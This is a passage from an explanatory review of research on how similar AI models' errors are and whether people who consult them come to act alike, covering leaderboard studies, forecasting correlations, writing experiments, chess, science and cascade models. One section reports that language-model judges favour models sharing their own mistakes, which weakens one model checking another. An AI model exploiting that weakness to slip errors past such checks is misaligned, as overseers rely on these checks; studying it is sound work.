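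Many of the less common metaphors came from five models that tend to offer several at once. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. Advice may follow a similar pattern. Farmers may choose differently when a chatbot lists three ways to sow maize, but they have much less room to do so when it recommends only one.

Neither study asked people for metaphors, so neither can show that models are more alike than people are. Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people on creative tasks and, according to Kim and colleagues, found that different models' answers were much more alike than different people's.

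### Agreement on wrong answers

Unlike a request for a metaphor for time, the question of how to prepare manioc has wrong answers. If two advisers both know the right answer to such a question, they will agree, and that is no cause for worry. Agreement is more informative when both are wrong, because they could have been wrong in different ways. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that both missed a multiple-choice question had picked the same wrong option. They used results from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

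| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures differ because HELM's questions have four options and most of Hugging Face's have ten. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than expected by chance. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and his co-authors compared the models' ratings with their own and found similar results.

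Models from the same company agreed more, but only by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy had a clearer effect, with more accurate models making more similar mistakes even when they came from different companies and differed in design. On HELM, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company has announced any connection between the two models. Users can't always tell from the brand whether a second model will give them an independent answer.

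Mistakes in answer keys could partly explain why more accurate models seem to make more similar errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 of every 100 questions. A model that scores 60% is marked wrong on 40 questions, at most 3 of them because of the key. A model that scores 90% is marked wrong on 10, and 3 of those may be correct answers. Two good models will agree on those 3 answers, which will then count as shared errors.

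Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion about accuracy with a different measure. They started from a formula that researchers had used to compare image classifiers:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, we should expect both to be right on 81% and both to be wrong on 1%, which makes 82% agreement. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their agreement is 9 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. Independent models score 0 and identical ones score 1. Goel and his co-authors refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by including the probability each model gave to each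 option.

Goel and colleagues used this measure to compare each of 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar they were. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, as chatbots are. That fits the idea that tuning makes models alike, though Goel and colleagues call their analysis of the causes preliminary.

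Goel and his co-authors also had nine models judge whether other models' answers were right, and the judges gave higher marks to models that made the same mistakes as they did. One version of Qwen judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice form of the test, by 51% to 41%. Across the nine judges, the link between similarity and marks remained after the researchers allowed for how good the judged models were. Asking one chatbot to check another is therefore a weaker check than it appears, because the checker is likely to approve mistakes it would have made itself.

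Kim and colleagues simulated a job market to show the effect on a whole population. Each firm ranked the applicants with a model picked at random and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used the models, about 20% got none. Not all of these rejections are errors, since firms that agreed perfectly on merit would all reject the same 75%. But if one firm's model underrates an applicant, the next firm's model may underrate them too.

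### How many independent advisers three models amount to

If errors are partly shared, each additional adviser contributes less than a fully independent one would. To work out how much less, suppose that n advisers each estimate some number, that their errors have the same variance s², and that any two advisers' errors have a correlation of r. The error of their average then has the variance

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

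With m independent advisers it would be s² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of advisers, which is the number of independent advisers whose average would be equally accurate:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0, m equals n, and if r is 1, m equals 1 however many advisers there are. For r above 0, m approaches 1/r as n grows and never exceeds it.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives a value of r for chatbots. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each event in 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. He defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, for an average of 0.77. In case the models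 had seen some outcomes in training, he removed the questions on which all three had been both right and extremely confident, and the average was then 0.78.

Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation for human forecasters between 0.1 and 0.3. The table shows what such correlations imply. Its middle column uses a value from a different test, on estimates of quantities.

| Advisers consulted | Correlation 0.2 (people) | Correlation 0.65 (models, quantities) | Correlation 0.77 (models, forecasts) |
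|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

On these figures, asking three people yields more independent opinions than asking a hundred chatbots. A single chatbot may still give more accurate advice than any one neighbour, in which case it makes sense to ask it, even if asking a second chatbot adds little.

The formula also leaves out any average error that the advisers share. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points. The correlation does not capture this overestimate because it measures how errors vary around each model's own average. Averaging the models' estimates would not remove the overestimate either.

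But Spiro's definition of error exaggerates the correlation. Suppose two forecasters both give an event a 50% chance, and 50% is correct. Both have an error of −0.5 if the event happens and +0.5 if it doesn't, so their errors match perfectly although neither made a mistake. If each also made independent slips of about 15 percentage points, their errors over many such events would still have a correlation of about 0.92. Any two sensible forecasters will look alike on this measure because the same events surprise both of them.

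The Metaculus community's forecasts help estimate how much of the models' shared error came from outcomes nobody could have predicted. The community's average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. If all of the community's error came from such outcomes, a rough calculation puts the correlation between the models' remaining errors at about 0.5. If only some of it did, the correlation is between 0.5 and 0.77. Three models would then be worth only 1.2 to 1.5 independent advisers. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect information the models all lacked rather than shared misjudgement, since they received only a title and a background description, while people on Metaculus could follow the news. The comparison with human forecasters is also loose, because their figure comes from other research.

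Surprise isn't a problem when the quantity being estimated is fixed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested 15 small models on Fermi questions, which require a rough estimate of a figure such as the number of piano tuners in a city.

In that 2026 paper, the average correlation between two models' errors is 0.83. A few questions with very large answers inflate the figure, and calculations that limit their influence give between 0.60 and 0.69. On one set of questions, averaging the answers of all 15 models did not reduce their typical bias, though it would have shrunk the bias almost fourfold if the errors had been independent. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others, so the similarity doesn't seem to come from how each company builds its models.

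Spiro suggests three possible sources of the similarity: the companies train on much the same internet text, they tune their models towards similar ideas of a helpful answer, and they use the same basic architecture. He can't distinguish between these with his data.

### Similar models or hard questions

Two pupils who have never met will both get the easy questions on an exam right and both miss many of the hard ones. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that earlier studies of AI models made too little allowance for this kind of overlap. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and his colleagues, so the criticism comes partly from within the same group.

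To say that models agree too much, a researcher needs a null model, an estimate of how often they would agree if they were independent. Goel's null model uses only each model's accuracy, and Kim's assumes that a model that misses a question picks among the wrong options at random. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of the easy half of a test and 30% of the hard half, and are otherwise independent. Each has an accuracy of 60%, so a null model based on accuracy predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on 52% of the questions. The actual rate is 82% on the easy questions and 58% on the hard ones, or 70% overall. The similarity formula then gives about 0.38, even though the models are alike only in finding the same questions hard.

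Jo and his co-authors replaced the simple null model with one that psychologists use to design exams. It gives each model an ability θ, and each question a level of ease d and a number a for how sharply it separates able from less able test-takers:

chance of a correct answer = Φ(aθ + d)

The function Φ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The null model treats every option of a question as a separate item, so it also allows for wrong options that are especially tempting. When only agreement that the null model couldn't explain was counted, much of the excess agreement in the leaderboard data that Kim had used disappeared, and some pairs of models went from strongly positive correlations to slightly negative ones.

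Goel and colleagues had found the models only slightly more similar on harder questions, so they did not think difficulty could explain their trend. But that comparison does not measure how much agreement arises because a test mixes hard and easy questions. In the example above, the two models are no more alike than chance within either half.

Jo and his co-authors show that a null model that accounts for question difficulty also has a weakness. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is, so researchers have to infer it from how many models get it wrong. If ten copies of one model answered a hundred questions, each question would get ten right answers or none. An analyst who saw only those results would conclude that some questions are very easy and the others very hard. The copies would then seem independent, because the inferred difficulty would account for all the agreement between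 them.

Something like this happened when Jo and his co-authors analysed OpenAI's models alone. The models showed almost no excess agreement until the researchers added models from other companies. They got the same result with 57 programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which looked unrelated until the researchers added other types of program. Comparing only similar models can therefore make it hard to see how similar they are. The researchers also prove that for any pattern of answers there is some null model that makes the answers look independent, so the data alone can't determine which null model is right.

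Jo and colleagues advise researchers to test a diverse set of models, to decide on theoretical grounds what a null model should account for, and to report whether the result holds under several reasonable choices. When they followed this advice, their results for HELM were inconclusive. Its models differ mainly in overall accuracy, which could mean that they are independent or that they are too similar for the analysis to detect what they share. The models on Hugging Face formed two clusters that corresponded more closely to who made the models than to which subjects they were good at, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there.

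This challenge matters less for the loss of variation and for shared mistakes, which depend more on how much the models agree than on why they agree. If a hard question leads every model to the same wrong answer, everyone who asks will get that answer. A family that gets the same bad advice from two chatbots is no better off because the question was hard. Kim's 60% also remains a fair description of how often two models on HELM give the same answer when both are wrong.

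Whether AI models have made things worse depends partly on why they share errors. A question that misleads every chatbot may also have misled the parents, neighbours and doctors whom people asked before, in which case there was less variety to lose. To find out, somebody would have to ask chatbots and the people they replace the same practical questions, and compare how often the members of each group give the same wrong answer. Leaderboard questions can't show this because they don't include a sample of the advice that people would otherwise have followed.

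### Tests on newer models

Most of these measurements are of models that few people would now choose. Two of the three models Spiro tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, as do many of those Kim and Goel tested. The newest model in the Copenhagen study is GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models from 21 families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a smaller pool of 15 leading models, all 15 were wrong together on 16 of 480 mixed questions and 6 of 200 hard ones, or about 3% of each set. If 15 independent models were each wrong on a fifth of the questions, they would all fail together less than once in ten billion questions. The actual rate was also far higher than the average correlation between pairs of models predicts, even with only one model per company. Models can differ on most questions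 and still all fail on the same few, so an average correlation will understate how often they all fail together, as will an effective number of advisers based on it.

The 22 questions are the dangerous ones for a population that relies on chatbots, because switching to another product doesn't help with them. But there are so few of them that errors in the answer key matter. If the key were wrong on half of them, the rate of real joint failure would fall to about 1.6%.

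A recent result suggests that leading models may be less alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares how far ten models deviated from the desired response on each of 62 tasks. Eight of them followed nearly the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.90. The two that did best, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other, which conflicts with the finding that better models make more similar errors. By the formula above, these two together would be equivalent to about 1.8 advisers.

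This comparison covers only one pair of models, though, and the scores measure how badly each model did on each task, not whether the two made the same mistakes. Differences between products help a population only if people use different products, and most American chatbot users use ChatGPT.

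## Whether people who consult the models come to act alike

Even if a chatbot gives ten thousand parents the same advice on weaning, they may forget it or keep doing what their own mothers did. Researchers have therefore also compared what people write, choose and do with and without AI. Most of this research is on texts, which an experimenter can collect within an hour. Less is on choices, and even less is on practices that can succeed or fail, such as chess openings.

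### Stories and hypotheses

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran an online experiment in which some people wrote short stories with ideas from a language model and others wrote without them. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative. But those stories were also more similar to each other than the stories people wrote alone.

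*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* describes a newer experiment that varied how much of the creative work the AI did. Stories combined more genres as the AI did more of the work, from an average of 3.45 without AI to 4.07 in the group that left the most to it. The stories also drew less on the writers' own experience and more on popular genres such as fantasy, crime and science fiction. So each story can become more varied while the group loses material that only one of its members had.

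In both experiments, the researchers decided who used AI. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens as a growing share of a population uses the same model. The researchers set four story tasks and four tasks that asked for a scientific hypothesis, such as why the stars might be vanishing one by one. For each task, they collected 50 texts from people working alone and 50 for each of several ways of working with an AI. These included editing the AI's draft, having the AI edit the person's draft, and copying the AI, for which the researchers used the AI's texts unchanged.

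They then mixed the texts in different proportions to imitate different levels of adoption, and measured how much two texts drawn at random differed in meaning. If a share x of the population uses the AI, this average difference is

D(x) = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

The comparison covers the average difference between two people who work alone, between two AI users, and between a user and a non-user. Diversity generally fell as more people adopted AI, and it fell most steeply when users copied the AI's output. It fell less when the person and the AI both contributed, but at full adoption it was still lower than among people working alone. Copying also improved quality the most and saved the most time, so people have good reasons to do it.

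*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on AI at work and suggests that some of the gains of weaker workers come from "passive pasting", which means handing in the AI's text unchanged. But nobody in the study by Nguyen and colleagues chose whether to adopt the AI. Their formula also assumes that non-users carry on as before, though in a village they may copy a neighbour who took the model's advice.

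The same formula works for practices if D is the chance that two households drawn at random use different methods. Suppose that every household that follows the model uses the one method it recommends, and that the other households keep their current methods.

| The recommended method | Nobody follows | 20% follow | 50% follow | 90% follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three equally common methods | 67% | 64% | 50% | 13% |
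| A method new to the district | 67% | 75% | 67% | 19% |
| The method that 80% use already, with two others at 10% each | 34% | 28% | 19% | 4% |

In the top row, variety hardly falls until many households follow the advice, because until then two households drawn at random are rarely both followers. Only a minority of American adults use chatbots for medical advice, and not all of them follow it, so a survey that found no convergence today would be weak evidence about what happens at higher levels of use. A model that recommends something new adds variety at first. Variety falls soonest, in proportional terms, when the model recommends what most people already do. This may happen often, because models learn to repeat common claims.

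### Similar wording and similar practice

A measure based on text can misjudge whether people act alike. Two farmers who let the same chatbot write to their seed merchant will send similar letters, even if one sows maize in March and the other in May. Two other farmers may both follow a chatbot's advice to sow in April but describe their work quite differently. The measure would score the first pair as alike and the second as different, but selection acts on what farmers do, and it is the second pair who sowed in the same month.

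The evidence for convergence in wording is the stronger of the two, and some of it comes from outside the laboratory. Sourati and colleagues cite research showing that writing style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing. On Reddit, AI use was associated with a loss of the small language habits that used to reveal a writer's personality or background. They also report that college application essays written by AI vary less and resemble those of affluent applicants.

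Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that wording accounts for part of the similarity in the experiments too. In one arrangement, the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the text. In another, people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote. Texts based on the AI's ideas were the more varied in both kinds of task, the opposite of what we would expect if shared ideas were the main cause of similarity. For hypotheses, they were also more varied than the texts of people working alone. This isn't proof, because people may have changed the AI's ideas as they wrote, and the AI may have made people's ideas more alike. But it means that a drop in a text-based score can't be read directly as a drop in the number of different ideas, let alone different practices.

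The same researchers also replaced the single model with a mixture of five models that answered in the voices of many invented characters. This preserved more diversity in most arrangements. In several of them, diversity was highest when only part of the population used the AI, as in the second row of the table.

### Choices that an AI makes for someone

A person who tells an AI agent to book a restaurant lets it choose where they eat, so its preferences directly determine their behaviour. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, compared choices made by AI agents with people's own. They measured the distinctiveness of the choices (how unpopular the chosen items were with everyone else) and the range of each person's choices.

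The first of the two studies used the records of 1,000 American Facebook users from 2007 to 2012. The researchers repeatedly took two pages that a user followed, such as those of a singer and a newspaper, and asked GPT-4o which to recommend. They ran it as a generic agent, which had no information about the user, and as a personalised agent, which was given the user's age, gender, ten other pages the user followed and a summary of the user's posts. After they removed unclear answers, 42,003 pairs remained. For comparison, they also picked one page from each pair at random.

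In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from catalogues of 150, making 12,097 choices in all. The agents picked the same number of items for each person, and the personalised agent had a summary of that person's ChatGPT history. The table gives the difference between the agents' choices and the human comparison in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

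| Study and agent | Distinctiveness | Range of topics | Range on a psychological measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages, generic | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| Facebook pages, personalised | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Films, books and podcasts, generic | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Films, books and podcasts, personalised | +0.74 | −0.02 | −0.18 |

Personalisation kept people more distinct from one another. In the second study, the personalised agents even chose less popular items than people chose for themselves. But personalisation tended to narrow each person's own range, because an agent personalised for someone who likes thrillers keeps picking thrillers. If the same held for farming, neighbours would still have different methods to compare, but each farmer would try fewer on her own land.

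People with uncommon tastes were also generally no more likely than anyone else to get uncommon picks from their personalised agents. The exception was when the agent had been given the person's own choices from the same catalogue, especially if it picked all the items at once.

Nobody in these studies was bound by an agent's choices, so the results show what would happen if people delegated completely and accepted whatever the agent picked. Another part of the second study was closer to ordinary advice, and the AI had hardly any influence. Some participants saw the catalogue in random order, some in an order set by ChatGPT, and some in an order ChatGPT had personalised for them. Their choices were about equally distinctive and varied, apart from a small difference in distinctiveness between the random and personalised orders. But an ordering is weak advice, and someone who has asked a question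 may take the answer more seriously.

Films also differ from feeding rules in that no choice of film is a mistake. If everyone watches the same ten films, they miss some pleasure, but nobody falls ill and no better film goes undiscovered for lack of a comparison.

### Chess openings and Go moves

A chess opening is more like a farming method, because some openings work better than others and a player soon sees whether she won. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied Lichess, a free website where players can ask Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, to analyse a finished game. Stockfish rates every move and shows what would have been better. Lichess doesn't reveal who asked for an analysis, so Riedl and Bogert used 403,010 games that 52,251 people had played against the site's bots, where the person who asked was almost certainly the human player. Players asked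 for an analysis of 15% of these games.

As players accumulated feedback, the variety of openings they used as a group declined. The decline could reflect what keen players are like. To separate the effect of feedback, Riedl and Bogert compared the variety of openings in the 15 days before and after each of 42 updates to the website between 2020 and 2023. The release notes for 24 of the updates included the word "analysis", and those for the other 18 did not.

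Variety fell by 0.14 standard deviations after the updates related to analysis. It rose by 0.19 after the unrelated updates and didn't change significantly around 100 dates without any update. The fall after the analysis-related updates was 0.27 standard deviations when measured with windows of 30 days on either side. Individual players also became slightly more likely to repeat a recent opening as they used more feedback.

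The causal claim rests on 42 dates, so this evidence is weaker than the number of players makes it look. The main result has a p-value of 0.043, just below the usual limit of 0.05. Updates came about every three weeks, so the periods around them overlap, although Riedl and Bogert adjusted their margins of error for days that count more than once. A word in the release notes is also only an indirect sign of how much feedback players received.

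Riedl and Bogert found no sign that players improved when their range of openings narrowed, as they might have by dropping bad ones. After adjusting for the tendency of motivated players to seek more feedback, they estimated that feedback had an average effect of zero on the accuracy of play. The adjustment depends on strong assumptions, including that discovering the analysis feature affects a player's later games only through the feedback.

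Professional Go players seem to have played less alike after AlphaGo's victory, and their decisions improved. Shin and colleagues (2023) compared their play before and after programs surpassed them, and found more moves in the later games that nobody had played before. Every professional could study the programs, so the comparison has no control group, and other changes in those years may have contributed.

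The chess and Go results are compatible because they are about different things. The Go result concerns novelty, meaning moves missing from the record of past games, while the chess result concerns variety, meaning how much players' openings differ on the same day. If all professionals adopted the same new move in the same month, novelty would rise and variety would fall. Selection needs both new moves to try and players who still use other moves for comparison. The players also differed, since Go professionals spend their working lives finding out why a program's move is good, while most people on Lichess play for fun.

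### What scientists study

A loss of variety in what scientists study could directly slow discovery. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for such a loss in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods and identified 310,957.

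Hao and colleagues then used another model to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of AI papers and of other papers and measured how widely each batch was spread across the space. The spread of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller overall, and it was smaller in more than 70% of over two hundred subfields. Scientists also engaged with one another 22% less in the work that followed AI papers.

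This comparison shows that the AI papers cluster more tightly than the others, but they made up only 0.75% of the total, so it doesn't show that the sciences as a whole have become narrower. Part of the clustering could come from wording, since AI papers on different subjects all mention neural networks or similar methods in their titles and abstracts.

Most of these papers also used AI as a research tool. Common methods included neural networks that recognise images and programs that sort data into classes. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers concentrate on subjects with plenty of data, because the methods need it. A biologist who picks a subject for its large dataset isn't deferring to a model about what to study. Hao and colleagues' results for recent generative AI are similar but preliminary.

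AlphaFold, an AI tool that predicts the structures of proteins, drew researchers towards neglected subjects instead. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins with no known structure before AlphaFold increased by 15% to 40% relative to basic research on proteins whose structures were already known. So far they have found no such shift in early drug development.

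*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also reports more novelty in research that uses AI, both in the subjects studied and in the way papers combine earlier ideas. This was only an association, and it depended on how the researchers used AI. Novelty was high where they had adapted the methods to their own field. As in Go, papers can be more novel while covering a narrower range.

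These studies suggest that the effect of an AI tool depends on where it makes work easier. AlphaFold filled gaps, so researchers moved into those areas. Methods that need large datasets draw researchers to areas where others have already collected a lot of data. A chatbot could make farmers' choices more or less varied, depending on whether they learn from it about a crop that nobody nearby has tried or get the advice that the best-documented farms already follow.

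### People who kept their own ideas

Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, recruited 503 people for a game in which players guess a hidden word, such as "satellite", and see how close each guess is in meaning. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses. Some groups consisted of people, some of copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some of both. In the mixed groups, a person or the AI, chosen at random, played each round. Groups began each round with the best guess from earlier rounds.

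The mixed groups did best, with their best guess in each round scoring 87.8 on average, compared with 65.3 for the AI groups. The human groups scored between the two and caught up with the mixed groups in the last two rounds. The AI groups repeated words most. Only 37% of the words in their games were distinct, compared with 58% in the mixed groups. The share was higher among people without AI, reaching 86% for people who played a whole game alone. Mixing people with AI therefore raised performance but didn't preserve all the variety of human players.

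People in mixed groups, however, made more varied guesses than people in all-human groups, so contact with the AI didn't make them more alike. The AI's guesses also became more varied when it played with people. Li and colleagues also tested groups of two different AI models, which scored 72.8, better than either model alone but well below the mixed groups. They cite a creative-writing experiment by Shiiku and co-authors (2025) in which the AI's texts became less diverse over time, while mixed groups started lower and gradually reached a balance between quality and diversity.

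The design left little room for deference. Players didn't know an AI might have made some of the guesses, and they saw a word and its score, not advice with reasons. They could also test every idea immediately. People who know a suggestion comes from an expert system and have to wait years for the result may behave differently.

Forecasters on Metaculus could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. Spiro, who had found that the models' forecasting errors are strongly correlated, also tested whether these forecasters had begun to share those errors. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. For each question, he compared the community's last forecast before November 2022 with its first from February 2023 onwards, and checked whether the later forecast was closer to those of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

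The community's forecasts had moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But news that arrives while a question is open moves everybody towards the truth. When Spiro allowed for this, the coefficient for the remaining movement towards the models was 0.023, which means that if the models' forecast was 10 percentage points above the community's old one, the community moved up by about 0.2 points. The p-value was 0.36, so even if the models had no influence, about a third of such studies would find a result at least this far from zero.

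The test found no statistically significant effect, but it was weak. It had only about a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of the size Spiro estimated. The data are compatible with anything from a slight push away from the models to a pull toward them of about 0.7 points in 10. Spiro adds that Metaculus users are unusually skilled and more accurate than the models, so they have little reason to defer. The community forecast is also a kind of median, so a few people following the models would hardly shift it.

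The timing weakens the test further. The second forecast was made as little as two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people regularly consulted chatbots. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't exist yet, so nobody could have copied their forecasts. The result is informative about experts in ChatGPT's first months, but much less so about ordinary users in 2026.

Spiro's other test compared the subjects on which people and models go wrong. He sorted 259 questions into five areas, including technology, health and economics, and calculated how far people and models over- or underestimated the chance of events in each area. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch, the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.87. In technology, for example, both people and models put the chances about 25 percentage points too high. On later questions the correlation was −0.28, and people had begun to underestimate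 the chances in technology. If users had been picking up the models' errors, the two sets should have become more alike.

The change could easily be due to chance, since there were five areas and only about 60 later questions, and Spiro's statistical check found it not significant. The earlier resemblance is only suggestive for the same reason. Spiro takes the resemblance to mean that the models learned human errors from human writing. If so, people who follow a chatbot may often keep a mistake they already had instead of picking up a new one. A comparison of people before and after ChatGPT would then find no convergence, because they already shared the mistake, but the chatbot might still make it harder for them to give up.

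### Health, child-rearing and farming

None of these studies followed families who had asked a chatbot how to feed a baby, treat a fever or plant a field. The closest material to health advice is 40 of Spiro's forecasting questions, which were about whether an event would happen, not what anyone should do. The wider experimental literature has a similar bias. More than 70% of the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, and most tested GPT models.

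It is hard to guess whether consulting the models would change household practices more or less than it changes stories and chess. Parents may be more likely to follow advice on a baby's fever than a writer is to use a story idea, because they are frightened and can't judge the answer themselves. But that advice competes with what the grandmother and the nurse say. Acting on advice can also be harder than pasting a paragraph into a story, since a farmer who changes her sowing date needs seed, labour and rain at the right time.

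The effect would also vary with the subject. A chatbot that repeats the official vaccination schedule removes hardly any variety if nearly all parents already follow that schedule. Chatbot advice would remove more variety on questions where families differ and no authority has settled the answer, such as when to wean or how to get a child to sleep.

To measure this, researchers would have to record what households do, not what they say or write. They could visit villages before and after a farming chatbot arrives, and compare them with villages that get it later. If sowing dates became more alike only where the chatbot was in use, that would be much better evidence that behaviour had converged than any similarity between texts. Researchers would also need to record harvests, because a loss of variety can be beneficial if everyone has switched to a better sowing date.

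## Why deferring can pay each person and cost the group

Households could come to follow the same advice without anyone forcing or fooling them, because it is usually sensible to follow someone who knows more than you do. But a group can end up worse off when all its members do this. Thirty years before ChatGPT, economists described one way this can happen.

### Imitation that hides evidence

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992), people face the same decision one after another, and each sees what earlier people chose. It is rational to consider those choices, because the earlier people may have known something useful. Banerjee shows that rational people then do what others are doing instead of using their own information, and that the result is inefficient. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) named this process an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion,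 Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade begins when a person does best by following the people ahead of her, regardless of her own information.

The standard illustration uses an urn that is equally likely to hold two red balls and one blue or two blue balls and one red. One at a time, people draw a ball in secret, put it back, and say aloud which colour they think is in the majority, each wanting only to be right.

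The first person names the colour she drew and is right two times in three. The second also names the colour he drew, assuming people trust their own ball when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose both say red. The third person can work out that both drew red. If she draws blue, she has two red draws against one blue. Each red draw doubles the odds of a red majority and each blue draw halves them, so the odds are 2 × 2 × ½, or two to one in favour of red. She therefore says red, as she would have with a red ball, so the fourth person learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

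A thousand people may now say red because of two balls. The first two draws have a 1 in 9 chance of both being the wrong colour and a 4 in 9 chance of both being the right one. Otherwise they cancel out and the next two people start again. So one cascade in five settles on the wrong colour. If 100 people had shown each other the balls they drew, the majority colour among those balls would have been wrong less than once in a thousand times.

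Joining a cascade makes sense for each person, because those who join are right 80% of the time, compared with 67% if they relied only on their own ball. Someone who ignored the crowd would lose 13 percentage points of accuracy, and only the people after her would benefit.

Cascades are also fragile, and Bikhchandani and colleagues use this to explain why mass behaviour can change suddenly. Even after a thousand people have said red, if one person shows everybody a blue ball, the next person's own draw matters again.

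Suppose everyone can also consult an adviser who is right 70% of the time, slightly more often than a single ball. Everyone, including the first person, follows the adviser even when their own ball disagrees, so the draws don't influence the answers. The first two people do better, because they would otherwise have been right 67% of the time, but everyone from the third person on does worse, because without the adviser they would have been right at least 74% of the time, rising towards 80%. An adviser who was right more than 80% of the time would leave nobody worse off. As with the maize farmers, the harm depends on the adviser being more accurate than each person alone but less accurate than the group could have been without the adviser.

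People in this example never see results until the game is over. In a real village, a wrong cascade can end when someone who does things differently has healthier children, but the cascade itself leaves nobody doing things differently. The example is a clear case of lost variation without lost effort, since everyone still draws a ball but nobody acts on the information.

### Two firms and one ranking

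A more accurate adviser can also make decisions worse even when nobody copies anyone else. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither firm knows how much. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest remaining candidate on its list.

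The proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must on average be better than the second on that list, which makes an independent opinion useful. Second, a firm that chooses second must be better off if its rival used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however good the evaluators are, some algorithm more accurate than them exists that each firm would choose whatever the other did, even though both would hire better people if neither used it.

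Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 1. Mistakes in ranking them follow the Mallows model, one of the two ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, by a factor of 2 for the evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm. An evaluator then ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

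| This firm uses | The other uses its own evaluator | The other uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 5.34 | 5.25 |
| The algorithm | 5.52 | 5.30 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whichever method its rival uses, so both use it and get 5.30. They would have got 5.34 if both had kept their evaluators. Firms that share a ranking hire its top two candidates, so they miss the best candidate whenever the algorithm ranks her last, which happens 12.4% of the time. With separate evaluators, the second firm may hire her if the first overlooks her, and both miss her only 11.6% of the time. The total is highest when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its evaluator, but that arrangement wouldn't last because the firm with the evaluator does worse and would want to switch.

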